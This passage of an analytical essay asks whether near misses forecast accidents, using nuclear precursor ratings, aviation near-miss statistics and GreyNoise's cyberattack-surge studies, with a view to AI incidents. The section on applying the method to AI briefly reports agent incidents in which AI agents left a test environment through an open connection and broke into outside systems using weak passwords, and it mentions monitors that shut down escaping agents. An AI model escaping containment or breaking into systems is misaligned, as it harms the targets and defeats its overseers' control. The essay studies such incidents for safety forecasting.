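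Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread the water level in the same way and cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor had been running at nearly full power, they took over two hours to find the open valve, and about half of the core melted.

Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost within the company. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, asked Babcock & Wilcox how operators would respond to a rising water level and falling pressure. The company took nine months to answer and never told its other customers about the concern. It also hadn't told its customers that these relief valves had stuck open nine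 times at its plants before the accident.

The utility that ran Three Mile Island was poorly equipped to learn from other plants. The analysts who screened reports from those plants had no nuclear background, the reports sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on them. The valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island a year before the accident. The utility then installed an indicator light, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and on the day of the accident it added to the confusion. Because the valve was not officially classified as "safety-related", the utility's quality checks did not cover it.

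The NRC set up the precursor programme only after the accident, although a review committee had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978. The ratings alone probably would not have singled out the 1977 event. NRC analysts later rated it at 1 in 1,000, just high enough to be significant. Eleven of the 15 significant precursors they list from 1977 and 1978 have higher ratings, including one of 3 in 10 at the Rancho Seco plant in California.

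Davis-Besse also had a cluster of three significant precursors in the eleven weeks ending December 11, 1977, each with a different immediate cause. The plant has had seven significant precursors altogether, the latest in 2002, but never a core-damage accident, so it would have been wrong to read the cluster as a sign that a serious accident was about to happen there. The first event, in September, mattered because the valve failure and the operators' mistake could both recur at any plant of that design. A forecaster would have learned this by studying how the event happened, and could easily have missed it by counting precursors.

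The rating may be too low for a plant at full power. Three Mile Island was the tenth time one of these valves had stuck open. If each of the ten had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the chance that at least one would was about 1%. Either the industry was very unlucky or the model underestimates how easily operators could make this mistake.

### Known errors and the replies

Adding up the ratings of all precursors counts some risks twice. For example, an accident might require a loss of grid power, which happens once in 20 years, while the generator is broken, which is the case 2% of the time. In 1,000 years of operation, the two should coincide once. An analyst who adds up the precursors will count 50 losses of grid power, each with a 0.02 probability of an accident, and 20 years with a broken generator, each with a 0.05 probability of losing grid power. Each group adds up to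 one expected accident, so the analyst's total is two instead of one.

Statisticians have proposed formulas to correct this overestimation. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the programme's main purpose is to identify, document and rank events. Overestimation matters less for that purpose, because a plant's ranking can be right even if every rating is somewhat too high.

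Missing accident paths are harder to handle, because a model gives no probability to a path that nobody included. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and began to consider high winds in 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. Yet the event with the highest rating since 1972 (4 in 10) was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, started by an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks. Analysts try to fill this gap by consulting other risk studies of the plant and judging whether the missing hazard would push an event over the cut-off.

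Some failures never reach the analysts. If a safety system has several identical pumps, the plant usually doesn't have to report the failure of one. Two such failures in different systems could overlap without anyone rating the combination. Analysts learn of some unreported failures through inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional staff.

Accidents are also too rare to test the ratings properly, although a rough check is possible. The ratings of all the significant precursors from 1972 until Three Mile Island add up to about 0.9 expected accidents, and there was one. The ratings since then add up to about 0.1, and there have been none. This is reassuring, but with a single accident, any expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6 would have passed the usual statistical test. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco alone account for three-quarters of the 0.9, and the NRC calculated the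 ratings after the accident.

Defenders of the method reply that the alternative, estimating the risk from accidents alone, is worse. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) argues that precursors make such estimates more accurate, using the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster as its example. A hierarchical model treats the rates at different sites as varying around a shared average, and estimates both together. The estimate for a site with little data can then draw on data from the other sites.

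### Whether the method would work for AI

Precursor analysis works in nuclear power largely because engineers know most of the paths to core damage. They can list the barriers because they built them, and regular testing shows how often each one fails. They also agree on which outcome to prevent.

Only part of such a map exists for AI agents. An agent that attacks an outside company has to get out of its test environment, find a target, break in, and do damage before someone stops it. Anthropic's incidents fit this path. The barrier to leaving the test environment was missing because of the open connection, and weak passwords made it easy to break in. But AI could cause serious harm in many other ways, and nobody has a list of them nearly as complete as the nuclear one.

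Even on a known path, multiplying the failure rates of the barriers could give a badly wrong estimate. A diesel generator that fails to start doesn't affect whether the crew can restore power some other way. But an agent that finds one route blocked may try another, and an agent skilled enough to pass the first barrier is more likely to pass the rest. The probabilities also change with every new model. Nuclear analysts can combine a decade of data because plants change slowly, whereas AI forecasters want to detect the same changes that make old data unusable.

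The other main condition is compulsory reporting. Tamuz explains that significant events are rare at any one plant, so the NRC has to combine reports from the whole country. Tamuz also warns that the number of voluntary reports rises and falls with people's incentives to report, which makes it a poor measure of safety. Compulsory reporting can also miss events, because one that doesn't fit the official definition may never be reported outside the plant. But the definition is the same for everyone. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which near misses to publish, and Anthropic's count grew in October partly because the company had lowered its own threshold.

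The NRC also keeps the programme separate from the staff who license plants, and it publishes every precursor in a searchable database. AI companies usually judge how serious their own incidents are, although METR's review of Anthropic's transcripts was a step towards outside assessment.

AI developers can repeat an incident, an advantage over nuclear engineers, who cannot replay a storm to see how often the second generator would have failed. A developer can restart an agent in a sealed copy of the network, from the moment it found the open connection, and count how often it then breaks in. If it does so in 30 of 200 runs, the conditional probability is about 15%, give or take five percentage points, measured without an event tree.

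## Aviation near misses and later accidents

Nuclear power has had too few accidents to show whether precursors predict them. Aviation has had more accidents, and it has millions of flights a year and several systems for reporting near misses, so researchers can compare near misses with the accidents that followed.

### Why fatal accidents are a slow guide

MIT researcher Arnold Barnett estimated in *Airlines as Baseball Players* that a passenger's chance of dying on a scheduled US jet flight in 2000–2009 was 1 in 23 million. At that level of safety, the number of crashes in a year is mostly luck. If fatal accidents happen at random once a year on average, about a quarter of years will have two or more. If the true rate then doubled, an analyst who knew the old rate exactly would need about five years of data to have an even chance of noticing.

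Comparing airlines is no easier. Barnett and Alexander Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), calculated each airline's *death risk per flight*, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die. A crash that kills a tenth of the passengers counts a tenth as much as one that kills everybody. USAir made 19% of the main US airlines' flights in 1987–1996 and had 53% of their losses by this measure. But if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11% chance of one of them having a share that large. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'.

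The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the same difficulty. Its *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* ranks eight airlines by death risk in three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked first in each decade, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two.

Near misses should reveal a change in risk sooner than accidents do. *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1989) explains that an aircraft has backups for most things that can break. If the main systems start failing more often, the backups catch nearly all the failures, so the odds of an accident might rise only from one in three million to one in two million. Detecting that change would take a great many crashes, but the failures are common enough to count.

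### What each source counts

The number of near misses counted depends heavily on who counts them. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, then searched almost every available record for earlier close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. These figures come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

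| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports (voluntary) | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports to NASA (voluntary) | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' reports (voluntary) | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' reports (mandatory) | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes (voluntary) | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
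| Cockpit collision alarms, from flight recorders | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | 20 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 |

Voluntary reports contain the most explanation. A pilot can describe what the controller said, or why the helicopter was hard to see. But the pilot has to notice the other aircraft, think the event worth reporting and find the time to write it up. Reports to the NASA system are confidential, and the FAA is not allowed to use them to punish anyone. This encourages people to file, but nobody can tell whether the reported events are typical.

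Mandatory reports should be more complete, since controllers must file one whenever aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In practice, these reports also depend on people's willingness to file them. A former member of the Washington tower's staff told the NTSB that such events were common and mostly went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad".

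Flight recorders work without anyone's cooperation, but they store only what the equipment detects. An airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets dangerously close. During a descent, it stops giving these instructions below 900 feet to limit false alarms near the ground. The recorders therefore showed some risk near bridges a few miles from the Washington airport and almost nothing close to the runways, where the collision happened. The system also gives a milder warning at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record it.

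Access is also limited, because airlines hold most of the recorder data and pass only a little of it to the FAA. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, add that the recorder data and the pilots' reports to airlines lack some identifying details and are kept for only three years, which makes comparisons over long periods difficult.

Radar covers every flight but doesn't record the context. Controllers at Washington often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye, which made many of the 15,214 encounters routine. There is also no official definition of "too close", and the looser of the two radar definitions in the table gives about 180 times as many events as the stricter one.

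### When reports rise faster than danger

In the 1980s the FAA and NASA both collected pilots' reports of near midair collisions. Reports to the FAA rose from 475 in 1983 to 1,063 in 1987, while reports to NASA fell from 450 to 371. Fewer than one in ten of the FAA's cases also appeared in NASA's data, so each agency had a small and different sample of the near collisions that occurred.

Oster and Zorn suggest that media attention to near collisions may make pilots more inclined to report them. After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in August 1986, controllers' reports of pilots breaking the rules rose, and the FAA thought that greater awareness among controllers was one reason. In 1985, the FAA had also changed how it processed near-collision reports.

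The mix of mild and severe cases can help show whether a rise in reports reflects more reporting or more danger. Pilots probably report most of their worst scares already, so a greater willingness to report should mainly add mild cases. Between 1985 and 1987, total reports to the FAA rose by 40%, while those it rated "critical", meaning that only luck had prevented a collision, fell from 180 to 171, so the increase looks like a change in reporting. The rise between 1983 and 1985 is harder to explain that way, because critical cases nearly doubled.

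Automatic detection can cause an even sharper jump in recorded incidents. In the early 1980s, controllers who let two aircraft get too close en route decided for themselves whether to report it. The FAA then introduced a program, which controllers called the "snitch patch", that recorded every violation. Recorded en-route errors rose from 429 in 1983 to 1,497 in 1984, while recorded errors near airports, where controllers still filed their own reports, rose only from 292 to 388. In later years, about four-fifths of the en-route errors were minor and only about 1% were major.

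Controllers then began to leave much more than the required five miles between aircraft, and in 1986 they got software that drew a five-mile circle around each one. By that year, en route errors had fallen to 808. Most of the 1984 rise came from the new program, but someone who had only the annual totals might have concluded that flying suddenly became dangerous that year and then became safe again.

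A low number of near-miss reports can be a bad sign, because pilots may not notice the near misses. The army unit that regularly flew helicopters around Washington had no hazard reports on file for the area. Its pilots often didn't know they had set off collision alarms in airliners, because their own helicopters gave no alarm. If the army had started telling them about these alarms, its near-miss reports would probably have risen from zero, and the flights would have been safer.

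### Whether incident rates predict accidents

Oster and Zorn correlated several kinds of incident with the number of midair collisions in the same year. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises.

| Type of incident | Years of data | Correlation with midair collisions |
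|---|---|---|
| Controllers' errors near airports | 8 | −0.03 |
| Controllers' errors en route, with automatic detection | 4 | 0.20 |
| Near midair collisions reported to NASA | 7 | −0.08 |
| Near midair collisions reported to the FAA | 5 | 0.44 |
| The same, "critical" cases only | 5 | 0.71 |
| Pilots' mistakes that brought aircraft too close together | 3 | 0.94 |

None of the six figures would pass the usual test of statistical significance, including the last two, which look impressive. With three years of data, two unrelated series will have a correlation at least as strong as 0.94, positive or negative, about one time in five. Two of the supposed warning signs also tended to move in opposite directions. Over the four years of automatic detection, controllers' errors had a correlation of −0.84 with the FAA's near midair collisions, although both are meant to measure the risk of the same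 accident.

These correlations also compare incidents and collisions within the same year. A leading indicator has to change before the accidents do. That is a harder test, and the data covered too few years to try it.

Barnett and Wang compared airlines instead of years. For January 1990 to March 1996, they correlated each major US airline's rate of non-fatal events with its death risk per flight. The correlations were all negative (−0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for non-fatal accidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents), so airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. Barnett had presented the same figures earlier in *Up Where We Belong* (1997), where he pointed out that removing the minor events made the indicator worse.

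Chance is a better explanation for the correlation of −0.34 than differences in reporting. If the comparison included ten airlines, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up about a third of the time with no real relationship. Careful airlines may report more, which could explain the result for incidents but hardly the one for accidents, which involve serious injury or substantial damage and are difficult to hide.

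Death risk is also very noisy. Barnett and Wang note that a single crash with no survivors can triple an airline's death risk. Even a perfect measure of how dangerous each airline was would have matched the deaths in those six years poorly. Their data therefore don't support the idea that airlines with more incidents are more dangerous, but they can't rule it out either.

The comparison over time is a bigger problem for using incidents as a warning. According to Barnett and Wang, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on US domestic flights doubled from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two-thirds. Better reporting may account for some of the rise. But Oster and Zorn give another reason not to expect a constant ratio of accidents to incidents. Engineers make dangerous situations rarer, and they also make them less likely to end in a crash. The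 second kind of improvement lowers the number of accidents to expect from a given number of incidents.

Ground-proximity warnings, for example, give a crew that flies too low towards a mountain time to climb. The crew has still made the mistake, and someone may still report it. According to Oster and colleagues, these devices have almost eliminated such crashes among the aircraft that carry them. Because the warnings prevent crashes but not the mistakes behind them, no fixed ratio like Heinrich's could hold for long. An AI developer that installs a monitor to shut down escaping agents might likewise see more recorded escapes and less harm.

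Two other studies, both summarised in the FAA's index, found no link. One, from 1988, compared incident and accident rates across large and small US airlines. It did find that the smaller airlines with more accidents had also faced more enforcement action, but did not establish which had led to the other. The other study, by the FAA in 1990, found no significant relationship between near midair collisions and actual ones. Near midair collisions were more frequent at busier airports and mostly reflected exposure to traffic.

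Researchers have had more success with groups of airlines, which have more accidents to compare. Oster and colleagues cite work by the economist Ian Savage, who found that in the early 1990s new US airlines had worse safety records than established ones.

### Weighting near misses by severity

Barnett later tried to make better use of near misses. With three MIT undergraduates, he scored about 5,000 incidents and accidents in US aviation from 1994 to 2008 by the average outcome of similar past events. Suppose 2% of the most serious runway incidents end in a fatal collision, and such a collision on average involves one scheduled flight and kills half of its passengers. Each of these incidents then counts as 0.01 of a total loss, whether or not anyone died in it. The nuclear regulator's ratings work the same way, but use an event tree instead of past outcomes.

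The adjusted figures are much steadier than those based on deaths alone. From 1995 to 1999, the adjusted risk per flight rose slightly, from 1 in 6.3 million to 1 in 5.8 million. The risk based on deaths alone fell about 20-fold, from 1 in 6.6 million to 1 in 129 million, so 1999 was probably a lucky year. By 2007 the adjusted risk had fallen to 1 in 14.8 million.

This method assumes that near misses matter, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. It also needs enough past accidents to calculate the weights. The United States had 199 runway incidents in the most serious category from 1994 to 2007 and three fatal ones, about one in 66. Scheduled US flights had 65 critical near collisions in the air from 1994 to 2008 and no collisions. Those figures are consistent with any ratio from zero to about one collision per 20 critical near misses. Barnett thought it artificial to set the risk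 at zero but found no obvious alternative.

In January 1998, the Flight Safety Foundation (1998) reported that US rates of runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway by mistake) and near midair collisions were both rising, with runway incursions rising steadily since 1993. But no scheduled US aircraft had a midair collision in the next ten years, and the risk of death per flight was 85% lower in 2007–2009 than in 1994–1996.

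### Which near misses airlines learn from

Airlines' responses to near misses also weaken the correlation. If an airline investigates a type of near miss and fixes the cause, the accident never happens, and the successful warning looks like a false alarm in the data.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used safety data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to study when airlines learn from near misses. Brigham Young University reported the findings in *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). Airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also learned from near misses, but only when the danger was obvious, which in practice meant types of event that had already caused crashes, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings.

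Airlines mostly ignored the kinds of near miss that had not yet led to an accident. Examples include a pilot falling ill during a flight, faulty cockpit displays, clumsy braking after landing, congestion on the taxiways and repeated false alarms. Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous mistake on 68% of flights, and that very few of these mistakes lead to an accident. Laboratory experiments have found that people also tend to take a lucky escape as reassurance.

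If this is right, near misses may be least predictive of accidents when everyone already recognises the danger, because airlines act on them. The types that nobody acts on are better candidates for a leading indicator, but people are also least likely to report them.

The advice to study everything is hard to follow in practice, though. With a mistake on two flights out of three, an airline has to choose which ones to study, and past fatal accidents are a sensible guide. AI developers have hardly any such accidents to draw on, so they would have to choose by working out how each near miss could have become more serious.

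### The runway close calls of 2023

In January and February 2023, airliners had near misses on runways in New York, Austin and several other US cities. The roughly half-dozen cases received heavy news coverage, and the FAA held a safety summit in March.

The number of serious runway incursions in the 2023 cluster was not very surprising by itself. Oster and colleagues report 1,353 runway incursions at US airports with control towers between 2004 and 2008, of which 8% were serious. At that rate, an average two-month period would have about four serious incursions, and roughly one period in five would have six or more. The normal rate may have been lower by 2023, which would make the cluster more unusual, so a forecaster would need to know the rate at that time before drawing any conclusion.

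Later that year, a New York Times investigation, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, found that near misses in NASA's database of voluntary reports had more than doubled in ten years, "though it is unclear whether that reflects worsening safety conditions or simply increased reporting". The same uncertainty applied to NASA's reports in the 1980s, when their number fell while the FAA's doubled.

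The cluster was a poor forecast. It pointed to runway collisions, but no US airliner had a fatal one in the next two years. The next major US airline disaster, in January 2025, was a midair collision near an airport that had not featured in the early cases. Reading the close calls as a sign of general strain in air traffic control would fit the Washington tower's workload problems, but a prediction that broad would also fit a large share of possible accidents.

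Two years without a fatal runway incursion are also only weak evidence that the danger had not risen. At the normal rate of three in 14 years, the chance of none in two years is 65%. If the danger had doubled in 2023, the chance would still be 42%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.65, so a forecaster who put the probability of a doubling at 50% should have lowered it only to about 39%. The FAA's response may have prevented an accident, which makes the quiet period even less informative.

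### Washington before the 2025 collision

The Washington records matched the later accident in both type and location. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls with helicopters for years, and several of their reports concerned runway 33, which the airliner was approaching. The radar data contained 85 very close encounters in 39 months, about one for every 11,000 commercial flights in or out, and all of them involved arriving airliners.

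The layout of the routes was even stronger evidence. Helicopters flew along the east bank of the Potomac at up to 200 feet, and an airliner on the normal path to runway 33 would pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter at that height. The chart didn't specify how close to the bank helicopters had to stay, and the vertical gap shrank as they moved out over the river. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, about half of the helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the height limit at some point.

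Local controllers had understood this long before. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They also wanted to mark the most dangerous places on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" on its charts are for movements on the ground. As at Davis-Besse, people learned more from studying how one near miss had happened than from counting near misses.

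The organisations with the data missed the danger. According to CBS News, FAA official Nick Fuller told the NTSB's hearing that neither the airlines, the army nor the FAA had identified it, and that most of the flights they examined had followed the rules. An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them, largely to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision.

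The pattern would have been hard to find for an analyst who didn't know what to look for. The 90 relevant mandatory reports were among 172,518 from the area, and the 85 from pilots were among 16,116. Comparing airports would not have helped much, because Washington had 13.9 collision alarms per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th out of 257 airports. That rate was misleadingly low because the alarms do not sound at the heights where planes and helicopters came closest.

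Nobody knows how many other places had a similar record but no collision, because the FAA did not routinely count close encounters in a standard way. After the accident, the FAA examined other US airports with helicopter routes and found hazards there too. The NTSB has recommended a single definition of a close encounter and a public database of these encounters, which would let analysts measure how often such a pattern comes before a crash.

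Nothing in the records indicated when a collision would happen. They showed a steady danger in one place, and the NTSB could not identify a burst of close calls beforehand. The share of northbound landings that used runway 33 had even fallen, from 8.0% in 2019 to 6.6% in 2024. A forecaster who predicted a collision within twelve months every May from 2013 onwards would have been wrong eleven times before being right.

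That forecaster would still have been worth listening to. One collision in twelve years is a very high rate for a single airport, given that scheduled flights in the whole country had none from 1994 to 2008. An 8% annual chance of a collision is too low to predict one in a given year, but it is more than enough reason to move a helicopter route.

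## Attack surges and later vulnerabilities in cybersecurity

Near misses are far more common in cybersecurity than in aviation, but they are harder to learn from because attackers look for another way in when defenders block the first. The causes of near misses in aviation change slowly, since nobody is trying to make airliners collide.

### Near misses when someone is attacking

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. Once public, it normally gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. If an attacker tries to use a vulnerability and a firewall blocks the attempt, that is a near miss. If a researcher finds the flaw and the developer fixes it before an attacker uses it, the flaw is a precursor, like a broken generator found in a routine check.

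Attackers also send *probes*, messages that test what software a computer is running. Most probes are not followed by an attack, so an organisation that counts each one as a near miss is mostly counting noise. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) ran about 300 decoy servers on Amazon's cloud for two years. The servers were contacted from about 15 million internet addresses, but only about 3,600 of those addresses sent attempts to exploit a newly published vulnerability.

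Attackers also change their behaviour once they know someone is watching. Bob Rudis is vice-president for data science at GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet. In The CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), he recalled that attackers used to scan the internet on a regular schedule to list who was running which product. Security companies began reporting these scans and helping customers block them, and the scans became much rarer.

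Rudis believes that attackers now find out which products a network runs mostly from commercial services that map the internet, and supplement this with bursts of attacks on vulnerabilities that are years old. Defenders tend to ignore these attacks because they fixed the flaws long ago, but attackers still learn from them which products are in use. If defenders start treating the bursts as a warning, attackers will have a reason to stop them or fake them.

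### GreyNoise's 2025 study

GreyNoise's *Early Warning Signals*, published in July 2025, tested whether these bursts come before new vulnerabilities. The company runs a network of sensors, which are computers set up to attract attackers. Its analysts searched the sensors' traffic since September 2024 for spikes, meaning attacks or scans that hit a product at a rate far above its usual range. They then checked when the next CVE came out for related products from the same manufacturer.

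GreyNoise found 216 spikes in attack activity and reported that a new vulnerability (CVE) followed within three weeks in 50% of cases and within six weeks in 80%. The pattern appeared only in business products at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access systems.

A connection is plausible because an attacker who has found a new flaw may want a fresh list of targets before using it. Other attackers may hear early about a flaw that a researcher or manufacturer is still working on. Rudis said that the study shows a correlation and that proving causation would take much more data.

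The 216 spikes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rudis said that the whole result was based on fewer than 30 CVEs. If 80% of the spikes were followed by a disclosure, that is about 173 spikes, or roughly six per CVE, and six spikes before the same disclosure are closer to one successful prediction than to six.

The result also depends on which products were included. GreyNoise sensibly left out brands such as D-Link and Linksys, which attackers probe constantly and which have so many CVEs that one would follow any spike. But Rudis said that the spikes that missed were in technologies not shown in the report, and that GreyNoise left out the graph of them because it was too complex. Choosing what to show partly by how well it fits can create a pattern where none exists. If twenty manufacturers had ten spikes each, and every spike had a 50% chance of being a hit, the eight with the best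 records would have a hit rate of about 65%.

The 80% figure is ambiguous. GreyNoise's summary gives it as a share of all spikes, but the report's web page describes it as a share of "pre-disclosure spikes". If the second version is right, the figure excludes spikes that no disclosure followed, so it would show how long the wait for a disclosure usually is, but not how often a spike is a false alarm.

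GreyNoise has a commercial interest in the result. GreyNoise's *Early warning* advertises a service that alerts customers to these spikes.

### The base-rate test

A hit rate of 80% is impressive only if the base rate, the share of ordinary six-week windows that contain a disclosure, is much lower. If a manufacturer publishes new vulnerabilities every month, every six-week window contains at least one, so a spike on any day will be a hit.

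Pauley and colleagues use a formula for this problem, which they take from earlier work on vulnerability disclosure:

skill = (observed rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A skill of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always right. The table gives the skill and the likelihood ratio (the odds of a disclosure after a spike divided by the usual odds) for GreyNoise's 80%.

| Assumed base rate | Gain in percentage points | Skill | Likelihood ratio |
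|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 10 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Neither GreyNoise's public summary of the 2025 study nor Rudis gave the base rate. The published numbers allow two rough checks, but their results conflict.

One test is whether disclosures cluster soon after spikes. If disclosures arrived at random at a steady rate, regardless of spikes, and 80% of six-week windows contained at least one, then about 55% of three-week windows would too. GreyNoise found a disclosure within three weeks of 50% of spikes, so disclosures were no more concentrated in those weeks than they would be by chance. However, the results could look similar if there were a real effect with a delay of about a month.

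The other check estimates the base rate from the number of CVEs. If 30 disclosures were spread evenly over eight technologies and ten months, only about 40% of six-week windows would contain one, so 80% would be a strong result. But the 30 may include only disclosures that followed a spike, in which case the base rate was higher.

GreyNoise could test whether the spikes predict new vulnerabilities by moving each spike to a random date, keeping the same manufacturer, and recounting how many are followed by one. The manufacturer needs to stay the same because popular products attract both more attacks and more researchers looking for flaws. Comparing against the average manufacturer would therefore make the spikes look more predictive than they are.

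### The 2026 follow-up

In April, GreyNoise (2026) announced a second study, *Ten Days Before Zero*, which covered 18 manufacturers over 103 days from mid-December 2025. The study found 104 surges, each a period of one or more days with unusually heavy traffic aimed at a product. The manufacturer of the targeted product disclosed a vulnerability within six weeks after 68 of the surges (65%), compared with 80% in the earlier study.

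SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* reports that a disclosure followed about half of the surges within three weeks, "36% more" than expected by chance. If this means 1.36 times as many, the base rate was about 37% and the likelihood ratio is 1.7. If it means 36 percentage points more, the base rate was about 14% and the ratio is 6.

The lower ratio is more plausible. The hits involved 33 vulnerabilities from 16 manufacturers, or about two per manufacturer in 103 days. At that rate, roughly a third of three-week windows would contain a disclosure even if these manufacturers had no other disclosures. A surge would then raise the probability of a disclosure in the next three weeks from 37% to 50%.

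The improvement may be real, but the surges again overlap. According to GreyNoise, eight surges came before the disclosure of one critical Cisco vulnerability, and six before a SonicWall one. Chance would produce an excess this large in only about one study in 250 if all 104 surges were independent, but in about one in ten if they carried only as much information as 33 independent surges. GreyNoise says in its summary that statistical testing ruled out coincidence, but doesn't explain whether the test allowed for the overlap.

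The waiting times are slightly more encouraging than in 2025. Among the surges that were hits, the median wait for a disclosure was 11 days, compared with about 16 if disclosures had come at one steady rate. But combining manufacturers that publish vulnerabilities at very different rates would also shorten the wait.

The type of attack made no clear difference. Cybersecurity Dive reports that disclosures followed 57% of the 42 scanning surges and 42% of the 12 surges in which attackers tried to run their own code on the devices. With only 12 cases in the second group, chance could easily explain the gap.

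A count of IP addresses can jump without any increase in attackers, because addresses can be forged. In one week of March 2026, GreyNoise recorded 242,666 new addresses apparently located in Hong Kong, nearly as many as in the rest of the world combined. Only 702 completed a connection, which suggests that most were forged. DShield's *Increase in Number of Sources January 3rd and 4th* describes a similar case. The number of addresses scanning the internet more than doubled in two days, and the extra ones turned out to be fake.

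In its report, GreyNoise advises readers not to expect a vulnerability when only the number of addresses has risen, and calls its findings "hypotheses worth investigating". The company's founder, Andrew Morris, was more confident in CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability*, where he described the pattern as "like clockwork now". But in GreyNoise's data, about a third of the surges were not followed by a disclosure within six weeks.

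Predictions made in advance would be a better test. ThaiCERT's *Massive 500% Surge in Scanning Activity Targeting Palo Alto Networks Login Portals* (2025) passed on a warning from GreyNoise in October 2025. The scanning resembled an earlier surge against Cisco devices and used some of the same infrastructure. That earlier surge came shortly before the disclosure of two zero-days. To score the prediction fairly, someone would have to decide beforehand how serious a new Palo Alto vulnerability must be to count. Otherwise a routine fix for a minor flaw would make the warning look correct.

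The test is also getting harder to pass, because the base rate is rising. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Suppose a manufacturer used to disclose a vulnerability every three weeks on average, so that 86% of six-week windows contained at least one disclosure. If the rate doubles, 98% will. A disclosure will then follow nearly every surge within six weeks, and the warning will be almost worthless unless it predicts something narrower, such as a critical flaw in a named product.

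No one seems to have independently replicated either study. In the closest academic work, Pauley and colleagues examined when attackers first used 63 new vulnerabilities. Attacks began after the vulnerability was published in 90% of cases, compared with 67% in a model where events happen in random order. This suggests that attackers seldom tried a new flaw on ordinary cloud servers before it was published. The result doesn't contradict GreyNoise's findings, because the surges GreyNoise reported often involve old flaws.

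That may have changed since their data ended in March 2023. GreyNoise cites a count for 2025 by the security company VulnCheck. Of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, attackers were already using nearly three in ten by the day of publication. VulnCheck's count covers attacks on all kinds of targets, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

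In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software companies then released fixes at a record rate. But on September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) again reported no matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

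Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a blog post for the NCSC, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. If that date is right, the rise had started while officials were still saying that they couldn't see one. The earlier statements may have concerned newly found software flaws, whereas many of the later attacks used older weaknesses such as forgotten passwords and keys. A forecaster who lowered an estimate in October because no cluster had appeared would have been relying on data that were weeks out of date.

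The sequence gives some support for treating near misses as a leading indicator. Flaws that defenders find and fix before attackers use them are precursors, and they increased months before the attacks did. AI probably drove both increases, first as researchers and companies used it to look for flaws and later as criminals used it. But this is a single case, and the June warning had already predicted it.

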